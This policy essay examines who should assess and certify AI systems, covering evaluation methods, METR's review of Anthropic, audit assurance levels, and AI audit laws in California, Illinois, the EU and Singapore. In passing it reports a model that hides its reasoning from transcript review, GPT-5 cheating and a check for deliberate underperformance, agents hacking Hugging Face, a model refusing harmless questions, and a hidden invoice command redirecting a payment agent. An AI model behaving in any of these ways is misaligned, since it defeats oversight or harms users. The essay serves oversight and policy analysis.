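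Many findings are also too new to write into a standard. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet. A certifier could have reported the results of every known test accurately that day and still relied too heavily on the model's transcripts. A scheme owner could also standardise a finding too early. If it copied Vaid's coding test into the rules for payment agents, vendors would have to pass the test before anyone knew whether it predicted misdirected payments.

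Many researchers work for the companies whose models they study, or alongside people who do. Lynch's co-authors include staff of Anthropic and of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), on how training shapes models' behaviour, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, though a note attributes its broader judgements to the Apollo Research authors. These ties can give researchers access to evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as the training-run records behind Google's finding about unmentioned shortcuts. But an employer can also decide what its researchers may share and whether they keep their jobs.

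### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported on 1 October that the company dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

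OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three dismissed researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents hacked Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's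 near-term interests. The letter also says they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak says he was doing his job, and the public accounts don't establish who is right. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and a researcher can share too much in good faith. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff may now tell outside assessors less, especially if they are unsure what the rules allow. A certification scheme that relies on interviews with a developer's staff could reduce such disputes by having the developer put in writing, before the assessment begins, what staff may share and with whom.

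## What do evaluation specialists contribute?

Safety researchers can describe how a command hidden in an invoice might make the bank's payment agent send money to a thief. Evaluation specialists measure how often that happens and assess how reliable the measurement is. Their score depends on choices that readers of the certificate usually can't see.

### Making a test

A tester starts by defining the property to measure. "Resists fraud" is too vague, because an agent that can spot a hidden command may not spot it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, is designed to measure reliability, meaning whether a model answers correctly again and again. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave the models no tools, so that the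 results would reflect the model alone. A tester of the bank's agent would include the tools and the approval screen, because the bank is buying them along with the model.

The tasks then have to represent the property. Kelly and colleagues collected social-media posts about models' elementary mistakes, worked out which skills were involved and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel got it wrong in four tries. Four people then attempted each question without a calculator or AI, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. They also wrote close variants of each question, for example by changing names or reordering clauses. Of 315 such sets, 64 failed the human check and 115 failed a later check for problems such as ambiguity, leaving 136 sets of four questions.

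Because the researchers looked for questions that models tend to get wrong, a model that fails 3% of them won't necessarily fail 3% of everyday requests. Similarly, the bank's tester could find weaknesses with a collection of the most deceptive forgeries, but would also need a sample of the invoices customers actually receive to estimate the bank's losses.

A tester also has to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. Many models have a setting for how much effort they spend on reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues raised it from low to high on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. A tester who used the low setting would have badly underestimated the model's arithmetic. If the test is for a dangerous ability, such as writing working attack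 code, an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. For the bank's agent, the tester should use the settings that customers will get and put the extra effort into the attacks.

A model might also hold back deliberately. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made the evaluators more confident that the results weren't misleading.

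Testers also have to repeat each trial. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, although the models' overall scores barely changed. One round may therefore be enough to rank agents, but it's weak evidence that a particular agent will pass a particular task next time.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

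Testers need to choose the pass rule before they see any results, because the same answers can produce very different scores under different rules. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times. Suppose a model gets three of the four questions in a set right every time, and the fourth right five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%.

To measure consistency, the researchers calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from each question's six are all correct. For the first three questions the chance is 1. For the fourth, there are 15 ways to draw four answers from six, and only five leave out the wrong answer, so the chance is one third. The score for the whole set is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. The one wrong answer lowers the model's score by 67 points under this rule, compared with 4 under the other.

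| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. If a certificate had a pass mark of 95%, six of the 18 models would pass on their single-try scores and none would pass on consistency. A vendor that chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could pick the one its product passed without publishing any false numbers.

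The right rule depends on how people will use the system. Someone who asks an AI for ideas can discard the bad ones, so one good answer in several may be enough. A payment agent can't try again once it has sent the money, so the bank needs it to be right every time.

A consistency score can also help the bank understand a model's errors. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because some of their errors recurred on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Testers can easily find a recurring error, and the bank can then send that kind of invoice to a person, but an occasional error may never appear during the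 assessment.

### Reporting uncertainty and exclusions

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% for consistency and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, each with a margin of error of more than five points. A scheme with a pass mark of 86% would certify GPT-6.2 Sol and reject Gemini 4 Neon, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. Testers need more trials when a certificate is supposed to rule out rarer failures.

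Testers should also report what they left out and how they counted responses that weren't answers. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals and answers cut off by a length limit as correct would have raised the model's consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The bank's agent should refuse to pay a forged invoice but not the rent, so a report that drops all refusals from the total would hide both correct and mistaken refusals.

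The grader, an older Google model called Gemini 3.1 Pro, can make mistakes too. When the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers marked wrong, it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. The researchers published 112 of the questions and kept 432 private, because a developer could train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it more reliable. If the test is used for certification, someone other than the vendor has to hold the private questions and vouch for them.

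### Technical evaluators and assurance professionals

Technical evaluators run tests, while assurance professionals carry out audits. A technical evaluator might find that the bank's agent rejects 99% of forged invoices. An assurance professional would check whether the vendor tested the version it sells, who can raise the payment limit, and what happened after the last complaint.

The two skills catch different errors. METR (2026) used both when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The reviewers read the underlying material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". They also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. They agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence,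 including METR's own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, they would probably have disagreed.

METR found the faulty survey evidence by reading the report, and its tests of the model may have kept it from rejecting a conclusion that was probably right. Certifying the bank's agent also requires both testing and document review, because a good test result is no use if the vendor ships a different version, and an agent with perfect records can still pay forged invoices. The certification body therefore needs people who can do each, and they need to talk to each other.

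### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues want to combine these skills in audits of the leading AI companies. In their definition of frontier AI auditing, a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's claims about safety and security. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

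The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal
- theft of models or users' data, and tampering with them
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

How confident an auditor can be depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

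| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | The system has no glaring problems | Abilities that are hard to draw out; differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
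| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of test logs; full safety cases; incident records; interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has very probably not hidden a major training run or safety gap | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
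| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has been trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun some of its internal tests, read records of its release decisions and check that the models they examined are the ones customers use. They still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

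The levels measure how strong the evidence is, so a higher level doesn't mean a safer company. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A bank that treated the levels as safety grades might still prefer that company to one whose AAL-1 audit found no problems.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They also wanted auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, since a company could otherwise improve its audit results by hiding its worst records.

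### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much access can add to an evaluation. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The study resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of records and interviews, though it covered only one question. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

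METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It used an index of many benchmarks to estimate that the current rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

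Internal data affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of which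 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so another expert can't look for one that METR overlooked. This matters more because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

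Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

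The wording mattered because two was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but judges that the models had plausibly already crossed this early-warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether the public sentence was true would have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2.

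A review published without redactions can be less thorough than a redacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report. METR's other review was more thorough, even though Anthropic removed some of its text.

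### The limits of evaluators' expertise

Many benchmarks are designed to show what models can do at their best. Kelly and colleagues found few leading benchmarks that measure consistency over repeated runs, and none that also makes small changes to the question across basic text and image tasks. A bank that wants to know how much an agent's behaviour varies may therefore find that nobody has measured it. Benchmarks also stop being informative as models improve. Nearly every model in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve nearly every set of questions at least once, so testing for that would hardly distinguish the best models from the worst. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

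Even a good benchmark may represent real work poorly. Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Specialists can narrow down such explanations, but they don't always have the data to choose between them.

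Skilled people are also scarce. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks, or half a working year for one person, to examine one question at one company. Six companies had promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and each has many models, computing sites and internal rules to examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms lacking some of the skills they need should subcontract or form consortia. They list increasing the supply of auditors without lowering their quality as one of the most urgent challenges.

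Specialists also have no authority to decide what result is acceptable. They can tell the bank that its agent paid three of 1,000 forged invoices, how uncertain that figure is and which kinds of forgery worked. Whether three is too many depends on how much customers would lose, who would compensate them and what they would gain from the agent. Similarly, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's threshold of two, so someone has to decide whether the company must act when it might have crossed the threshold or only when it almost certainly has.

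## What do regulators contribute?

Public authorities can impose requirements on companies without the companies' consent, using four powers that the other groups mostly lack. An evaluation specialist can show that the bank's payment agent pays too many forged invoices, but can't force the vendor to open its records or stop selling the agent. METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it.

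### Four public powers

Regulators can compel access. A vendor that gives an assessor access voluntarily can limit what the assessor sees, whereas a law can penalize refusal. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A contract can also secure access, but only from the other party. The bank could insist on seeing the vendor's test logs, but it has no contract with the frontier developer whose model the vendor rents.

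Regulators can also recognise or license assessors. Private accreditation bodies already recognise some, but buyers are free to ignore that recognition. A government can go further and forbid anyone without a licence from doing the work, as it does in medicine.

A certificate's legal effect also depends on public authority. A law can require a certificate before a product can be sold, make it count as proof that the maker has met its duties, or let a court weigh it as evidence. The bank and the vendor can agree on what a certificate means, but they can't decide how a court will treat it when a customer sues.

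Finally, regulators can fine a vendor and, under some laws, order its agent off the market. If the owner of a private scheme withdraws a certificate, the vendor can still sell the agent.

### California's rules for assessors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws regulate the people who assess AI systems, and neither requires a developer to have its AI assessed.

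Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations. The enacted text on GovBuddy, a website that tracks bills, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending one. There is no deadline for the first designation. The agency has to consider at least whether an applicant:

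- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest (it may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result)
- is free from that company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management

Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the agency decides who can hold the title and the organisations largely decide how to test. The law gives nobody the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable. An earlier version came closer. It would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with Californian law and more demanding standards for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the commission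 and both sets of standards on 24 August, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance, BSA (2026), a trade association. They passed the bill six days later.

Both laws use the term "covered AI audit" narrowly, to mean an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether a developer had done both would be covered. A test of how often the bank's agent pays forged invoices would not be covered unless a state law required the vendor to control that risk.

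AB 1405 regulates the auditors who do this work. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides details such as its certifications, the Californian laws it audits against, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law doesn't require the agency to check an applicant's competence first, so registration is weaker evidence of competence than a designation under SB 813 should be. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the law as banning unregistered auditors from any AI audit, but the ban applies only to covered ones.

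Registered auditors must also follow independence rules. They may not audit a system they helped to build, and nobody working on an audit may seek a job with the audited company during the audit. A firm may not assign anyone who worked for that company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. An auditor that breaks the rules risks removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General.

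The audit report has to list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. That could be very useful to the bank, for instance if the auditor never saw the software that approves first payments to new accounts. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited, so the bank would need to get it from the vendor. Neither law gives auditors a right to see a company's records, so if the vendor withholds a document, the auditor can report the gap but can't force the vendor to provide the document.

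### Is assessment in California voluntary?

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organisation or undergo a covered AI audit before developing or using an AI system. It also offers companies little legal protection for doing so. The first version would have given civil immunity for harm from certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators later weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care, then dropped the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

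If the agent sends a customer's $3,000 to a fraudster and the customer sues the vendor, the vendor can show the court a favourable audit. The customer can reply that the auditor never tested transfers to new payees, and the court can consider both. If the audit gave the vendor immunity, the customer might have no claim, however poor the audit was. But weaker protection gives vendors less reason to pay for an audit that nobody requires.

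BSA opposed the bill even after the August cuts. It argued that California was creating a class of government-designated assessors before deciding which uses of AI needed outside assessment or what the assessors should examine. BSA (2026) had earlier said the two bills "put the cart before the horse". In its letter, BSA also pointed out that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, although customers and courts may take a state designation as a sign of quality. It expected companies to buy audits defensively once courts could consider them, which would make the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. BSA preferred risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves.

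BSA is right to worry about qualifications, since a state title for a weak assessor could mislead buyers more than no title. The agency can still fix this, because it writes the criteria and could require accreditation. The objection about timing is less convincing, because if California waited until a law required audits, companies would have to hire auditors that no state had vetted. BSA also wanted the law to rule out using the absence of an audit as proof of fault. Under the enacted text, failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself, but the text doesn't mention the absence of an audit.

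OpenAI is a member of BSA but supported both bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, but that California could help establish the rules until Congress acted. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now backed, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement suggests that at least one frontier developer finds the laws tolerable. But it came on the day Newsom signed them, ten days after legislators had passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). SB 813 also doesn't require OpenAI to do anything.

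### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois took the opposite approach and started by requiring audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found no equivalent requirement in the Californian or New York laws on frontier developers. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026).

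DLA Piper (2026) explains that the audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks, and that the auditor must describe any failure to comply. The developer writes the framework, but the state decides which subjects it must address. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists these subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. Because the developer sets its own limits on these subjects, the auditor can establish whether the developer kept to them but not whether they were strict enough, as with the White House accord.

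An audit of this kind is still useful, because an outsider would notice if a developer ignored its published policy. METR disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, and an Illinois auditor would have to answer the same sort of question. Anthropic invited METR in, whereas Illinois will require developers to have an audit, although they will still choose the auditor.

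Illinois also gets some information directly from developers. According to *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), a summary by the Illinois Senate GOP, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which an assessor of finished products would never see.

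Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must be audited, and is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A developer that skipped one such audit and paid the maximum fine would roughly break even, apart from the damage to its reputation, though a second violation could cost three times as much.

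Illinois's audit requirement starts on the last day that California's agency has to publish its criteria for designation, and a year before the deadline for California's registry. Developers will therefore probably choose their first Illinois auditors without much help from the criteria or the registry. Virginia may eventually offer another list. The Transparency Coalition reports that a 2026 law there, HB 797, required a state commission to study and recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors.

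### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, and sets requirements for systems built for them. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own system and declares that it meets the requirements. Under ISO's definitions, this is a first-party declaration, so it doesn't count as certification.

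Some systems must go through a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A company that makes biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, needs one unless it has fully applied the EU's recognised technical standards. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment, which often also involves a notified body.

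The provider normally chooses the notified body, which examines the provider's quality-management system and technical documents. For uses on the high-risk list, the notified body's certificate lasts up to four years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority decides whether it meets the requirements, instead of a private assessor.

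Companies that break the high-risk rules, most of which the EU has postponed, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is more than ten times Illinois's maximum for a first violation. But the bank's agent would probably not count as high-risk, since the list includes credit scoring but not paying bills, so the bank could buy it in Paris without a notified body having reviewed it.

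The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *LawAI Research Notes II*, a legal memo comparing the Code with several American state bills, describes the Code's "Model Report", which includes independent evaluations of the model and independent reviews of its security. If the frontier developer behind the bank's agent signed the Code, its model might face more outside scrutiny in Europe than the agent built on it.

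### Accredited testers in Singapore

Singapore's programme accredits the testers of AI systems. Accreditation alone doesn't require vendors to hire these testers, nor does it set a score that products must reach. A bank in Singapore could have more confidence in a fraud test from an accredited tester, but it would still have to decide whether paying three forged invoices in 1,000 was acceptable.

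| Place | What the state decides | What it leaves to others | Is outside assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Who is an independent verification organisation; who may conduct covered AI audits; rules on auditors' independence | Acceptable risk, test methods, choice of assessor and verdict | No |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Which developers need an audit and how often; what a safety framework must address; penalties | The framework's limits and the choice of auditor, to the developer; the findings, to the auditor | Yes, every year from 2028 |
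| EU (high-risk systems) | Which uses are high-risk; general requirements; who is a notified body; penalties | Technical detail, to standards bodies; most verdicts, to providers; others, to notified bodies | For some systems |
| Singapore (accreditation) | Which testers to recognise | Acceptable risk and the use of the result | Not through accreditation alone |

### The US federal position

Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Pritzker said states had to protect people because the federal government was unwilling to step in, and that Newsom called for national rules. The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements, including the White House accord. Under a June 2026 executive order, it also has a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

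The administration has not published this framework, and people disagree about whether it should. The companies taking part may well understand what it requires, as the White House official told Curi. There is a good reason to keep some test questions secret, but officials could still publish the risks they test for and what counts as a pass. Without that information, the bank can't tell whether federal testing of the underlying model covered anything relevant to payments.

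Proposals in Congress differ on whether assessors should need a licence. In a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, states would license independent verification organisations to audit frontier developers. *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*, from the software company Airia, describes this as oversight after a model's release, with no federal agency able to veto the release. The draft would override states' own requirements for developers for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Airia points out that the licensed organisations would still need to know what to audit.

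A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

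If assessors need a licence, the government can revoke it when one approves whatever it is paid to examine. Without that requirement, a developer could choose a firm with lower standards. The case against requiring a licence is that skilled evaluators are scarce and that METR did careful work at Anthropic without one, but METR also had a reputation to protect. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

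### Technical capacity

Before a regulator can formally recognise good assessors, it has to be able to tell which ones are good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. California's agency might receive one application that relies on reading models' written reasoning and another that relies on thousands of simulated payments. It would have to judge both methods while specialists still disagreed about them.

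However, regulators can draw on outside expertise. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Including competitors is sensible because each has a reason to point out a test that favours a rival. But they may all want tests that every one of them can pass, so the agency still needs a few staff who can recognise self-interested advice.

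### Speed

SB 813 was introduced in the California Senate in February 2025, but the agency's criteria may not appear until January 2028. Frontier developers will release many new models in that time. The usual reply to concerns about this delay is that a law can set lasting duties and leave the details to people who can change them faster. For example, California's agency must review its criteria regularly, and Illinois requires developers to update their frameworks every year.

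BSA, however, thinks that California acted too early. Both complaints are partly right, because some parts of a scheme go out of date faster than others. A rule against auditing your own work will probably still make sense in ten years, so there is little reason to delay it, whereas a compulsory benchmark could be obsolete before any auditor used it. SB 813 handles this reasonably well by putting the main rules on independence in the statute and leaving the choice of methods open, although assessors who use different methods are harder to compare.

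### Political change

*LawAI Research Notes II* describes a trend of legislators removing outside audit requirements from frontier AI bills in New York and California. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for whether the model was used in high-risk settings. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and Congress could overrule the states. If Congress passed something like the Obernolte-Trahan draft in 2027, Illinois's audit requirement might be suspended just as it was due to begin.

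A statute is harder to undo than a company's promise, especially when it has broad support. No senator voted against the final version of SB 813, and LegiScan classifies the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan. State laws may also shape a federal one. Lehane wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

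### Jurisdiction

A bank in Texas may buy an Ohio vendor's agent that runs on a California company's model, and none of these companies answers to all three states for everything it does. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that state rules still reach beyond state borders, since most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a national standard in practice.

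That is plausible for a safety framework, which covers a whole company, and for an audit of whether the company follows it. It is less plausible for SB 813, because a company that doesn't have to use a designated assessor in California has no legal reason to use one in Texas. State laws also do little about a foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. The vendor could build the bank's agent on such a model, and American regulators might be unable to inspect how the developer trained it.

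BSA worries that every state will write its own rules for assessors. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements, where practicable. *LawAI Research Notes II* proposes that developers use the EU's Model Report as the core of a single set of evidence for several governments. This would save developers from repeating tests, but each government would still have to decide whether the evidence met its requirements.

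## What do enterprise users contribute?

The bank will have to deal with its payment agent's mistakes whether or not any law requires a certificate. Customers will complain to the bank rather than to the vendor or the frontier developer, and the bank's staff will try to get the money back. The staff will also see how the agent behaves with real customers, which no assessor can fully reproduce.

### Fathom's interviews

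Fathom's *The Missing Layer* draws on conversations with leaders in healthcare, financial services, real estate and AI assurance. Fathom, an organisation that argues for shared standards and independent assessment of AI, quotes four of them by name. Two work for organisations that use AI: Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health System, and Steve Abbott, head of government affairs at Gusto, whose HR platform has more than 500,000 customers. Dave Garland manages Second Century Ventures, the investment arm of the National Association of Realtors, and Rumman Chowdhury leads Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI. They describe specific difficulties that a scheme owner could address, but four people chosen by a supporter of independent assessment can't show how common those difficulties are.

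Garland said that older industries are being asked to take all the liability for systems they don't control or fully audit. He distrusts vendors' badges, and first asks who validated the product and "under whose financial leverage". In his view, a badge from a firm that approved a limited demonstration is marketing. He also complained that vendors treat a frontier model's good reputation as evidence for their own products, which he compared to calling a car with a faulty steering wheel safe because of its engine.

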